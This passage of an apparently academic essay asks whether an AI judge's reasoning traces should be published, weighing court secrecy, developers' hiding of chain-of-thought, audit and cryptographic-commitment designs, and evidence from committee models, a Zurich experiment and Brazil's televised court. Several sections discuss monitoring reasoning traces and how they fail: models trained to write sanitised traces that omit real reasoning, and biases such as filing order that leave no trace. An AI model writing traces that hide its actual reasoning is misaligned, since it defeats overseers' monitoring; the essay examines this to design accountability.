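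Bankless, a crypto news outlet, objects that fixing the model and the prompt does not guarantee the same answer every time. The hardware runs thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish varies slightly. These variations can add up to a different answer, so a losing party could run the same prompt again and get the opposite result.

None of these proposals would require the operator to publish activations for each case. Caputo comes closest, suggesting that an agency could run a fixed set of test cases before and after retraining a model and compare the activations to find out whether the model's reasoning has shifted.

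### The judges' arguments applied to a machine

A model does not fear for its reputation, so the argument from candour applies to it only if publicity changes its output in some other way. The related worry that judges may cling to positions they have taken in public is weaker still for an AI adjudicator, because its operator can start a fresh run without access to the earlier one. Within a single run, a model may stick to a conclusion because the conclusion already appears in its earlier text, but this would happen whether or not anyone published the trace.

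Azizi wanted to hide EU judges' votes because governments could refuse to renew a judge's term. An AI adjudicator has no term to renew, but a government that dislikes its rulings could put pressure on the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to replace it. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* warns that advanced AI may threaten judicial independence and finds it unclear how to protect it. Keeping the system's process secret would do little to prevent such pressure, since the ruling itself shows which way the system decided. Publishing the instructions and the log of changes would help more, because outsiders could then spot interference.

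Other arguments for secrecy concern the public and apply to an AI adjudicator as much as to a court. Azizi feared that a visible split among judges makes a judgment look optional. Similarly, if the operator disclosed that only sixty of a hundred runs had favoured the woman who sent the glance, the police might treat the ruling as a matter of chance and think they could win next time.

Disclosing an AI adjudicator's full record makes finality a bigger problem. A lawyer can examine a model without anyone having to testify, but the full record gives the losing side thousands of words in which to find a bad step, and perhaps the chance to rerun the case until it gets a favorable ruling. A court that disclosed the full record would need a rule about which discrepancies matter. For instance, it might set aside a ruling only if most of a fixed number of new runs went the other way.

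The record also contains information about people other than the judge. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that automated decisions often draw on health or financial details, which the law may forbid the operator to publish. Courts can remove names from a judgment, but finding every identifying detail in a long trace would be harder, and nobody can check a file of activations just by reading it.

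### How an audience could still change the rulings

A model may generate different text when its input indicates that outsiders will read its output. The operator's instructions or a party's filing might mention publication, and the training text might include articles about the court's practice. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, but it makes the effect easier to measure. The operator can run the same cases with and without a sentence announcing that the trace will be public, and compare the rulings.

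Public reaction to published traces can also shape later versions of the model. If newspapers mock a trace in which the system considered an offensive argument before rejecting it, the developer can train the next version not to write such things, or the court can switch to a rival model with more presentable traces. The new model might then rely on an argument of that kind without writing it down. If the court never retrains or replaces its model, public reaction cannot change the model. But a developer who expects publication can still train the model to write presentable traces before the court adopts it, so the court would also need to know how the developer trained it.

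A court that permanently froze its model could not correct the model's mistakes by retraining it. Caputo offers a compromise for agencies. They could retrain their systems, but if a change substantially altered the outcomes, the factors that drive them or the treatment of particular groups, they would have to give public notice, update the dossier and explain the expected effects.

Disclosure can help litigants game the system. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax authorities, which keep some signs of fraud secret because cheats would otherwise avoid them. The comparison only partly fits a court, because people who learn how a court reads Article 12 and change their behaviour are usually obeying the law. But a lawyer who learns from published traces that the system favours whichever filing comes first can win by filing first, without having the better case.

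Freezing the model makes gaming worse, because a trick that works once will keep working. If the weights are public too, a lawyer could privately test thousands of drafts and file the most successful one. Honest reviewers could find the same weaknesses, but the court could respond only by changing its procedure, for example by running every case twice, once with each side's filings first.

A competitor can train its own model on published traces, a practice called distillation, even if the original model is frozen. A developer that fears such copying may refuse to supply a model, though copying does not directly make the court's rulings worse. Litigants can also practise on a good copy.

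### Collegiality in a panel of models

Judges on a panel can correct each other, and much of the case for secrecy is that it protects this exchange. Developers can also have several models work on one case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* describes systems in which one model looks for the applicable law while another checks for conflicts, or in which two models argue for opposite sides. According to the paper, a falsehood from one model can spread through the whole system, and models that debate each other may converge on a wrong answer.

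A panel made from copies of one model is like a single judge deciding the case several times, since the copies have the same weights and probably the same blind spots. Models from different developers are likely to disagree more usefully. *Thumb on the scale* proposes measuring the share of rulings that change with another developer's model. This would show how often the models disagree, but not which is right.

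The operator could also arrange the discussion in ways that a court cannot. Each model could decide before seeing the others' answers, which would keep the initial answers independent more reliably than the East German practice of having junior judges vote first. The models could then exchange drafts, and the log would show which models changed their answers and what each had just read.

Models do not lose face when they concede a point, so a panel's exchanges could be public without making agreement harder. But the models might still have to make a joint text vague to agree on it. Publishing each model's reasons separately, as the first US Justices did with theirs, would avoid this. Even then, if the operator regularly replaced models that dissented, the panel would eventually contain only models that tend to agree.

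### The developers' case for hiding traces

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early commercial reasoning model, and decided not to show users its raw traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company wanted to be able to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. For this, it wrote, the model needed "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its policies or to please users. The company hid the traces because, without that training, they might contain things it did not want users to see.

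OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" and user experience among its reasons, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. To offset some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and showed users a model-written summary.

This resembles the argument that judges speak more freely in private. But a judge might censor himself in front of an audience, whereas here the developer might censor the model through training. OpenAI also meant to read the traces itself, so they would not be secret from everyone.

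The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, applied the argument to the whole industry in its January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief advises developers to avoid training traces to "look nice" where possible, and declines to recommend that they publish their models' internal traces. The Forum wants developers to be able to keep traces faithful without outside pressure to sanitise them. It does not oppose publication in every case, and its argument concerns disclosure to the public rather than to auditors. It also wants developers to test how clear and faithful their models' traces are, and to report the results where appropriate.

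The Forum describes traces as useful but fragile evidence. They are most likely to expose harmful behaviour that requires complex reasoning, because the model has to do that reasoning in text, but they can miss behaviour that requires little reasoning. For example, an AI adjudicator could favour whichever filing comes first without writing any reasoning about it, and its trace might still look sound.

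Critics reply that outsiders cannot check anything when the traces are hidden. Willison (2024), who builds software with language models, complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* on the day of the release that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. He considered the policy a big step backwards for transparency. He took OpenAI's reference to "competitive advantage" to mean that the company wanted to stop rivals from training their models on its traces.

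*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, points out that users who receive only a summary cannot check it against the trace, let alone check the trace against the model's computation. The post contrasts OpenAI with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which showed users the full traces of its R1 model, and with Anthropic, which also showed full traces at the time. Anthropic now returns at most a summary, so a court should not assume that a developer's voluntary openness will last. The post proposes giving complete traces to businesses that use AI for critical work, giving researchers enough data to test the traces, and letting regulators audit decisions, but it does not demand full publication.

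The developers' worry about training is reasonable, but their commercial interests favour the same policy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced it. The worry also justifies less secrecy than most large developers practise. Showing traces to an auditor in confidence creates much less pressure to polish them than publishing them does. The auditor could also check whether the developer had trained the model to produce good-looking traces anyway, which the public cannot do when both the traces and the training are secret.

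### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

| Design | Who can see the record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed audit | Approved auditors | At any time |
| Delayed release | Everyone | After a set period, or when the court retires the model |
| Disclosure on appeal | The parties and the appeal court | When a party challenges the ruling |
| Cryptographic commitment | Whoever the rules allow | Later, with proof that nobody altered the record |

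In a sealed audit, the operator stores the full record of every case and the auditor chooses which ones to examine. The auditor reads the traces, reruns the case with changes such as swapped filings, and publishes the findings but not the record. Under Caputo's version for government agencies, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a set audit procedure and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. If a supplier claimed its model was a trade secret, the court could order the supplier to show the details confidentially to the judges and the claimant's experts. Caputo wants outside auditors as well as the agency's own, because internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots. Because the public could not see the evidence, it would still have to trust the people who had.

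Delayed release follows the example of courts that open their archives after decades. For an AI adjudicator, the obvious date is the day the court retires the model, since litigants can no longer exploit it. A court that intends to keep one model forever has no such date, and release after a set period would expose a system still in use. If the court replaces its models, reactions to the old traces may influence how developers train the next one.

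Delayed release can also fail because people forget about it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) studies the secrecy of US court orders that let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. It cites Judge Stephen Smith, who found that courts often lose track of these orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent in practice. A member of the public would have to discover that an order existed, confirm that its secrecy had expired and ask for it. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, stating how long the order would stay secret and why. An AI adjudicator's operator could publish a similar sheet with every ruling and set the software to release the record on the stated date.

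Disclosure on appeal takes less work, because the operator prepares records only for disputed cases. US courts have ordered something similar for software whose output one side uses against the other. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) lists rulings in New Jersey and Virginia that gave parties access to source code, while other rulings gave them only documentation. But a party has to suspect an error before challenging it, and sometimes the person best placed to notice an error benefits from it. Kroll and colleagues observe that people who review their own cases are poorly placed to deal with mistakes in their favour, or with patterns that appear only across many cases. The woman who won because of the order of the filings has no reason to appeal. The police could appeal and discover the problem, but they would not learn how many other cases the order of filings had decided.

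A cryptographic commitment lets the operator keep a record secret now and prove later that nobody has changed it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. One simple version uses a hash function, *H*, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Finding a second file that produces the same string is practically impossible. On the day of the ruling, the operator takes the record *r*, adds a long random key *k*, and publishes

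*c* = *H*(*k*, *r*).

Nobody can learn anything useful about the record from the string *c* while *k* stays secret. To open the record, the operator hands over *r* and *k*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If anyone has changed even one word of the trace, the result will not match *c*.

An operator might also try to remove an entire case. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, deals with this by linking the records. The hash for case *i* includes the hash for the case before it:

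*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Deleting or changing an old record changes every later hash, and these hashes then no longer match the checkpoints the operator has already published. The design commits to sensitive details separately, so the log need not contain them. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) uses linked records of each decision's inputs, reasoning trace and outcome, and periodically posts a hash of them to a public blockchain.

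A dishonest operator could still run a case twenty times and commit only to the run it liked. To prevent this in software that makes random choices, Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random numbers from one starting number, called a seed, which the operator records. Several people who distrust each other, such as the two parties, can produce the seed together, and nobody can predict it as long as at least one of them contributes a random number. The operator would have to commit to the model, instructions and filings before anyone knew the seed. A reviewer could then replay the case, provided the software also ran its calculations in a fixed order to avoid the variation that Bankless describes.

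The operator can sometimes prove that it followed the rules without disclosing the record. It commits separately to the decision procedure, the inputs and the outcome, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the procedure produces that outcome from those inputs. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a large language model would be a very demanding one. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes such proofs for legal processes in which even the rules are secret. An AI adjudicator that applies a public constitution would have less need for them.

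Frankle and colleagues note that no technology can by itself ensure that a log matches what happened, so cryptography cannot establish that the record was true when the operator made it. An operator could also destroy the key or refuse to hand it over. Everyone would then know that it had broken its promise, but not what the record contained. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could punish the operator and assume that the missing file would have counted against it, as US courts may do when a party destroys electronic evidence. In an AI court, the people affected would also need a remedy, such as a new hearing.

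A commitment also doesn't settle who may see the record, so a court would have to combine it with another design. The court could publish a commitment with every ruling, let auditors open a random sample, and let the parties open their own record on appeal. Through the sample, auditors might find cases like the woman's, in which the winner has no reason to complain. Developers would still have some incentive to make the traces look good, but probably less than if the court published every trace on the day of the ruling.

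## Formal models of observed committees and a laboratory test

According to the argument from candour, judges speak less freely and cling to their first opinions when outsiders can listen. Economists have studied this with mathematical career-concerns models, which describe people who decide on someone else's behalf and whose future depends on their reputation for ability. In these models, being observed can make people work harder, imitate what an able person would do, or show off. Which of these happens depends on what the decision-makers know about themselves and what the observers can see.

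### Working harder

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied a manager whose pay depends on how able employers believe him to be. Employers cannot see ability directly. They see output, which also depends on effort and luck, so a manager who works harder this year will look more able in later years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, give the resulting level of effort, *e*, as the solution to

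*C*′(*e*) = Σⱼ βʲ · *n* / (*k* + *jn*), for *j* = 1, 2, 3, …

The left side is the disutility of a little more effort. The right side adds up what that effort earns in each later year *j*, with β discounting more distant rewards. Here *k* is the precision with which employers already know the manager's ability, and *n* is the precision with which a year's output reveals it. The fraction is the weight this year's output will have in their estimate *j* years from now.

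If *k* and *n* are both 1, this year's output gets a weight of 1/2 in next year's estimate. If closer observation raises *n* to 3, the weight rises to 3/4, and effort pays better. This is the discipline effect, and it is weaker for a veteran whose ability employers already know well. With *k* at 9, the same improvement in observation raises the weight only from 1/10 to 1/4. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics but found the results qualitatively unchanged.

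For a judge, effort would mostly mean reading the file and researching the law before the panel meets.

### Conforming

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows with a numerical example that observation can also lead people to ignore useful evidence. In the example, an engineer checks machines for a hidden fault. Half the machines have the fault and half of all engineers are good, but engineers don't know whether they are good. A good engineer's test always detects a fault. On a sound machine, a good engineer's test is right only half the time, and a bad engineer's test is right half the time on any machine.

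Suppose the client learns only whether the engineer was right. An engineer who was right is good with probability 3/5, and one who was wrong is good with probability 1/3. The engineer therefore wants to be right, reports what the test showed, and is right 5/8 of the time.

Suppose the client also sees what the engineer reported. If engineers report honestly, one who reports a real fault is good with probability 2/3, and one who misses a fault is certainly bad. On a sound machine, either report leaves the probability at 1/2. Reporting a fault therefore never makes an engineer look worse than passing the machine, and sometimes makes them look better, so an engineer whose test found nothing will report a fault anyway. As a result, engineers give the same report whatever they find and are right only half the time. This is the conformity effect, in which people do what observers expect an able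 person to do.

The harm depends on one finding being much better evidence of ability than the other. If good engineers correctly passed at least three-quarters of sound machines, engineers would still report honestly, and seeing the reports would help the client tell good engineers from bad ones.

Prat distinguishes between observing a decision and observing its consequences. Fear of being proved wrong deters conformity, so observers who are likely to learn whether a decision was right can watch the decision itself with less risk. He also argues that a promise not to look is hard to keep, because once the engineer has reported, the client always gains by seeing the report, and gains most when the expectation of being seen does the most damage. A court that decided case by case whether to open its deliberations would face the same temptation, so its judges could count on secrecy only if a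 rule bound the court in advance.

Committee members also face pressure to agree. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models two members who must both vote for a project before it can go ahead. Neither knows whether he is competent. Competent members always reach the same view, so a disagreement shows that at least one member is not competent, and both therefore want to appear united. If each starts with a 50% chance of being competent, observers raise that estimate to 60% when the committee adopts the project, because adoption implies that the members agreed. They lower it to about 45% when the committee rejects it. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes adopt a project they expect to do harm.

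This differs from the conformity in Prat's model, because the committee agrees in public but may choose the option that seemed less likely to be right. Visser and Swank's model also fits courts better in one respect, since its observers never learn whether the decision was correct. Azizi defended the EU Court's single judgment as a way to protect the authority of the law, but members in Visser and Swank's model would want a single voice even without that reason, because it protects their own reputations.

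Forcing such a committee to publish transcripts may not reveal much. Swank, Swank and Visser (2008), in *How Committees of Experts Interact with the Outside World*, argue that the members will meet privately beforehand. Howard reported a rumour that Swiss judges did this.

### Contrarian behaviour

Observation can have the opposite effect on people who know how able they are, as the economist Gilat Levy showed for committees in 2007. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma 2022) describes her model, in which public voting leads competent members to vote too often against the option that looked more likely beforehand, to set themselves apart from the incompetent. Anyone can follow the odds, so going against them looks like a sign of knowledge. Hansen and colleagues conclude from this and related work that people unsure of their ability tend to conform when observed,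 while people who know their ability tend to exaggerate their differences. A confident judge on a public panel might therefore dissent too often.

### Two members who can talk before they vote

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2016, final version 2018), Fehrler and Hughes model a committee whose members privately know whether they are experts and talk before voting. The two members choose between keeping the status quo and changing it. Each option is equally likely to be right, and a change needs both votes. With probability *q*, a member is an expert and knows the right answer. Otherwise, he receives a hint that is correct with probability *s*, which is above one half. The members first tell each other which option their information favours, then discuss how good that information is, and then vote. Afterwards everyone learns the right answer, and each member's payoff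 is the probability that an observer assigns to his being an expert.

Under secrecy, the observer sees only the decision and has to give both members the same rating. The members therefore share an interest in getting it right, and they tell each other everything. If either is an expert, they decide correctly. They can go wrong only if neither is an expert, which has probability (1 − *q*)². In that case both hints are wrong with probability (1 − *s*)², and the hints conflict with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). When they conflict, the members choose at random and are wrong half the time. The total probability of an error is

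(1 − *q*)² [(1 − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)] = (1 − *q*)²(1 − *s*).

Under full transparency, the observer sees the discussion and both votes. Nobody will admit to being a non-expert, so claims about expertise become uninformative. Members also stop changing their minds. An expert would never vote against his own information, so a member who announces one option and votes for the other must be a non-expert, and his rating falls to zero even if his vote is right.

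With *q* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.55, consider a non-expert whose hint favours the status quo and whose colleague announces the opposite. Because the colleague might be an expert, the colleague's view has about a 62% chance of being right and the non-expert's about 38%. A member who votes correctly gets a rating of *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*), which is also about 38%. The non-expert can therefore expect a rating of about 14% if he keeps to his view and zero if he switches, so he votes for the option he thinks is probably wrong.

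Because both members now vote on their own information alone, a wrongful change happens only if both are non-experts with wrong hints, which has probability

(1 − *q*)²(1 − *s*)².

When a change would be right, the committee fails to make it unless both members have correct information. The probability of failure is

1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)².

With the same values of *q* and *s*, the error rate under secrecy is 25.3%, whichever option is right. Under full transparency, the error rate is 11.4% when the status quo is right and 56.1% when it is wrong, an average of 33.8%.

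Fehrler and Hughes also considered a committee that publishes its votes but keeps its discussion private. They predicted the same error rate as under secrecy, because members could pool their information in private and then vote together.

### The experiment in Zurich

In May 2013, Fehrler and Hughes tested these predictions on 132 students in Zurich. Each session lasted 20 rounds. In every round, the computer formed groups of two voters and an observer, and chose a blue or a red jar at random. Each voter had a 25% chance of being an expert, who was told the jar's colour. Non-experts saw one ball from the jar, which matched the jar's colour 55% of the time. Blue was the status quo, so the group chose red only if both voters did. The voters sent each other a message about their colour, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be an expert,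 and that estimate determined the voter's pay. Under secrecy, the observer gave a single estimate for both voters.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the status quo was right: predicted / observed | Errors when a change was right: predicted / observed | All errors: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 25.3% / 28.3% | 25.3% / 25.8% | 25.3% / 27.0% |
| The decision and the votes | 25.3% / 15.5% | 25.3% / 46.1% | 25.3% / 30.8% |
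| The votes and the discussion | 11.4% / 15.8% | 56.1% / 50.7% | 33.8% / 33.3% |

Full transparency shifted errors in the predicted directions, and both differences from secrecy were statistically significant. The evidence that it increased errors overall is weaker. The overall difference is 6.3 percentage points, but the two averages have standard errors of 3.1 and 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

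The clearest effect appeared in groups with one expert, when a change was right and the non-expert had seen a ball of the wrong colour. These groups never made a mistake under secrecy but were wrong 45% of the time under full transparency, although one member knew the answer. The model had predicted that they would always be wrong under full transparency. Some non-experts changed their votes, perhaps because the observers punished them less than in the model. Switching after a colleague claimed to be an expert cost only 0.65 Swiss francs on average.

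The observer also changed what members said in the chats. Under secrecy, about 92% of members said whether they were experts, and almost none lied. With the observer watching, only half did, and half of those who claimed to be experts were lying. Silence also became more common in later rounds, which suggests the students were learning to hide their weaknesses.

Publishing only the votes produced roughly as many errors as full transparency, contrary to Fehrler and Hughes's prediction. In private discussion, 19% of experts lied about which colour they had seen. An expert loses nothing when a colleague votes wrongly, and stands out more. The US Supreme Court also publishes its final votes and keeps its conference secret. If judges behaved like the students, secret discussion would protect candour only when the votes were secret too, as they are at the EU Court.

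### When an observer might prefer transparency

Full transparency makes change harder, because both members have to favour it on their own information. An observer who mainly fears wrongful change may prefer transparency even if it causes more errors overall. In the model, transparency prevents about 14 wrongful changes for every 100 cases in which the status quo is right, and causes about 31 failures to change for every 100 cases in which it is wrong. The observer should therefore prefer transparency if a wrongful change is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful failure to change. Many people would say that convicting an innocent person is at least that much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

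The experiment paid observers three times as much for a correct decision when the status quo was right as when it was wrong. Observers earned slightly more under full transparency than under secrecy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Transparency can also help when members have a stake in the result. Mattozzi and Nakaguma ran an experiment in 2021 with 216 students in Bologna, who voted in groups of three and could abstain. Each student earned a bonus if the group chose a particular colour, whether or not it was correct. When the bonus was large, groups decided correctly 77.8% of the time under "public" voting and 66.5% under "secret" voting, because more of the informed students voted for the correct colour. When the bonus was small, the two rates were nearly the same over the whole experiment, but secret voting did better in the last five rounds. No observers rated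 these students. Instead, a correct vote earned nine extra points under "public" voting and one under "secret" voting. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a reward that public voting is assumed to provide.

An institution can also disclose a panel's biases without naming the biased members. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models experts who publish signed reports and who each lean towards one answer, for instance because an industry funds them. If the public knows which way each expert leans, it discounts a report that follows the lean but also excuses it. Publishing only how many experts lean each way removes the excuse and still lets the public interpret the panel's reports. For large panels in which almost everyone follows their lean, the reputational reward for following contrary evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under named disclosure,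 and five times as large under published counts. The experts never confer, and the truth eventually becomes known, so the model fits a scientific advisory panel better than a court.

### Which assumptions fit a court

The committee members in Fehrler and Hughes's model care only about their reputations. A judge seeking a second six-year term at the EU Court may care a lot about hers, and a US Justice with life tenure probably cares less, but both presumably also want to decide correctly. This would make them more willing to change their minds than the model predicts.

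Members must also know how good their information is. Fehrler and Hughes point out that otherwise members would have no reason to stick to an announced view, and transparency would do at least as well as secrecy. Judges probably fall somewhere in between. A former tax lawyer knows she is the specialist in a tax case, but few judges can be sure how good their judgment is on a new constitutional question.

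Observers in the experiment learned the right answer after every round. Courts rarely learn it, except when, for example, DNA evidence clears a convicted person. Most panels also decide by majority. In an earlier version of their paper, Fehrler and Hughes wrote that members of larger committees would behave the same way, though error rates would differ.

The experiment also excluded the discipline effect, because a computer gave the students their information and they could not get more by working harder. It could therefore detect harm from conformity but not the main benefit claimed for openness. Measuring both requires real decision-makers who prepare for their meetings, such as those at the US Federal Reserve and Brazil's Supreme Court.

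### Which assumptions an AI adjudicator would have to meet

The result would carry over to an AI adjudicator only if something had the same effect as concern for reputation. A frozen model has no reputation to protect, but training can have a similar effect. In the Zurich experiment, members who announced the wrong colour and then voted for the right one received ratings about 21 points lower than members who were right throughout. The lower ratings were reasonable, since these members were less often experts. If people who rate reasoning traces during training also mark down visible changes of mind, the model will learn to write traces with fewer of them, even without a motive to look clever. Training on a legibility score that penalises reversals could cause the same problem.

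The system would also need some information about its own reliability that reviewers lack. In the experiment, non-experts could hide their ignorance by claiming to be experts or staying silent. An AI adjudicator's operator can make such concealment harder by publishing the results of repeated runs of the case.

The votes of a panel of language models might stay the same for reasons unrelated to observers. In the simulations reported in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), discussion seldom changed the models' initial preferences substantively, partly because each model had a fixed persona.

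The discipline effect would apply mainly to the people in charge, since a frozen model does not prepare harder when the public is watching. Its operator might pay for a higher effort setting or test the system more thoroughly. The operator can also give reviewers the kind of information that Prat considers safe by running the system on cases that the governing text clearly settles, like the one about the glance, and publishing how often it gets them right. The better reviewers can check results this way, the less a developer gains from a trace that only looks right.

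## What happened when deliberations became public

Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare records from before and after two groups of decision-makers gained a new audience for their discussions. Brazil's Supreme Court began broadcasting its sessions live in 2002. In 1993, the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, had kept transcripts of the committee's meetings and would publish them.

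### Brazil's televised court

Brazil's Supreme Court received more than 57,000 new cases in 2016, and single justices or panels of five handle most of its work. All eleven justices sit together for the main constitutional questions. One justice, chosen at random as rapporteur, reads out a summary of the case, and each side then has fifteen minutes to argue. The rapporteur then reads out a vote, which in Brazil means a reasoned opinion, and the other justices follow, starting with the most junior. They often bring written texts and interrupt each other, and any of them can halt the case by asking for more time to study it. The court publishes the separate opinions with a transcript of the discussion and does not issue a single majority opinion.

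The public could attend these sessions long before 2002, so television enlarged the audience rather than ending secrecy. *Television and Judicial Behavior* (Lopes, 2018) reports that the court's president at the time, Marco Aurélio Mello, seems to have decided alone to televise them. A colleague recalled asking him why the justices had not voted on it, and he answered that he would have lost. This helps the research because it makes it less likely that the cameras arrived only after most of the justices had started to seek publicity.

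Lopes collected the full court's 1,678 final decisions between 1988 and 2015 in cases that challenge a law directly, outside any ordinary dispute. Of these, 373 concerned federal laws and 1,305 state laws. A ruling on a state law affects only that state, so Lopes assumed that few people would watch state cases and that cameras would change the justices' behaviour mainly in federal cases.

| Average | Federal laws: before / after television | State laws: before / after television |
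|---|---|---|
| Pages per vote | 2.6 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| Pages of discussion per case | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0.3 / 2.5 |
| Dissents per case | 1.1 / 1.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

He estimated the effect of television using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Votes in federal cases grew by 3.84 pages, while votes in state cases shrank by 0.05. If both would have changed by the same amount without television, television added 3.84 + 0.05 = 3.89 pages to each vote in a federal case. Adjusting for the year, the justice, the outcome, the party that brought the case and a few other features lowers the estimate to 2.2 pages. For discussions, the same method gives an increase of 8.8 pages per case, or 5.3 after adjustment.

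Lopes also repeated the analysis without the first five years, when the court was still working out how to interpret a new constitution, and the last five, which included a whole semester in 2012 spent on one corruption case. The adjusted estimates fell to 1.5 pages per vote and 3.0 pages of discussion, but both remained statistically significant.

The weakness of this design is that the court televised the state cases too. Discussion in those cases also grew, from 0.3 to 2.5 pages. If the cameras caused that growth, subtracting it understates their effect on federal cases. But Lopes also found signs that the justices cut back on state cases to make time for the ones people would watch. If they did, the subtraction counts the time saved on state cases as extra length in federal ones and overstates the effect.

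The timing also casts some doubt on the role of television. Discussions in federal cases had begun to lengthen in the late 1990s, before the cameras came, and Lopes detects an effect on votes only when he includes cases up to the end of 2005. He thinks the effect was delayed because the channel spread slowly to more cable providers and news programmes took time to start using its footage. A gradual change in the kind of federal laws that people challenged could produce a similar pattern. Still, a tenfold increase in discussion is hard to explain without television, and many of the justices themselves blame the cameras.

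### What the justices thought of the cameras

*Big Brother is Watching the Court* (2018) draws on confidential interviews that da Silva held with 17 current and former justices between 2011 and 2013. They generally found it hard to change an opinion once they had given it in public. One called it "quite impossible", partly because a justice who has studied a case for so long has already persuaded himself. Another had seen cases in which he thought a colleague would have switched if they had first discussed the matter in private, where switching would not have looked like an embarrassing retreat.

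The justices who said they could change their minds in public often doubted that their colleagues could. Similarly, several claimed to forget the cameras but complained that others performed for them. One compared judges to atoms, which behave differently under observation, but said the cameras did not influence him. Only one seemed to realise that all the justices would probably deny being influenced. Da Silva suggests that the cameras may matter most before the session, when the justices write opinions they know they will read on air. A justice who sincerely forgets the cameras in the courtroom could therefore still have written the opinion with them in mind.

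The interviews help to explain why votes became longer. One retired justice recalled that colleagues who agreed with the rapporteur used to simply say so, which let the court settle even hard cases quickly. When another justice urged a colleague who was agreeing at length to finish, the colleague turned to the camera and replied, "no, people out there are listening to me". A third complained that the court now sometimes decided one or two cases in a session when it could have decided at least ten.

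It is less clear that television made the justices more reluctant to change sides. They had been reading prepared opinions in public for decades before the broadcasts began, and writing a long opinion commits its author to a position whether or not it is televised. The interviews also depend on memory and on how well people can judge themselves. Four sitting justices refused to take part, and da Silva could not interview any women.

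The court used to hold private meetings, called sessions of the council, before some of its most controversial cases. One retired justice said he had known colleagues to change their opinions during these meetings. Two others said the meetings died out after Marco Aurélio, who later brought in television, joined the court and refused to participate. Nearly all the justices still want some form of public deliberation, but when da Silva asked them to design an ideal court, only four of the 17 included live broadcasts. Most of the others thought the court could never remove the cameras.

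### Whether Brazilian justices dissent more

In Lopes's full sample, television nearly doubled the odds of a dissenting vote in federal cases relative to state cases. When he removed the first and last five years, the effect nearly disappeared. He suspects the original result came from an unexplained rise in dissent after 2010, not from the cameras.

Rosevear, Hartmann and Arguelhes (2024), in *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court*, examined a much larger set of 2.23 million votes, covering every kind of case from 1988 to mid-2023. After adjusting for factors such as case complexity and the justice's background, they found that a vote of the full court was 1.5 percentage points more likely to be a dissent if the session was televised. That is a substantial increase, since only 4.1% of the full court's votes were dissents. But they found no significant effect in direct challenges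 to laws, the only kind of case that Lopes studied. They cite Lopes as support for their overall result, although his finding on dissent failed his own check. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that television changed the rate of dissent in direct challenges.

The effect was much larger in the five-member panels, which the court began to televise only in 2020. The pandemic and a large expansion of online voting came at the same time, so television may not explain the whole effect. One judge, Marco Aurélio, cast about two-thirds of all the dissenting votes in Rosevear and colleagues' data. Without him, the effect of television on the full court falls to 1.1 percentage points.

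Da Silva's justices had complained that consensus was in decline. An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, which da Silva cites, found no decline in the share of unanimous decisions. He replies that the justices meant that colleagues who agreed with the rapporteur now insisted on giving their own opinions, which can happen even when a decision is unanimous.

The Brazilian evidence therefore fits only part of the conformity effect. The justices have not become more reluctant to dissent, and they may dissent more in some kinds of case. They may be less willing to change their minds, but the evidence for this comes from interviews, because none of these studies counted how often justices changed sides.

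Television also covers less of the court's work than its reputation suggests. Since 2016 the justices have made 82% of their collective rulings through an online system, where each justice uploads a vote within a set period and there is no live discussion to film.

Mexico's Supreme Court also broadcasts its deliberations, according to da Silva, but it is probably a less useful test than Brazil's. Lopes cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Staton on how the Mexican court uses openness strategically to build its legitimacy and power. If a court opens its sessions as part of a wider campaign like this, researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the cameras from those of the campaign.

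### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee meets about eight times a year to set US interest rates. It has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them take part in the discussion, but only twelve can vote at any one time. They first take turns describing the state of the economy, after preparing for several weeks. When Alan Greenspan was chairman, from 1987 to 2006, he then proposed a policy, the others responded and the committee voted.

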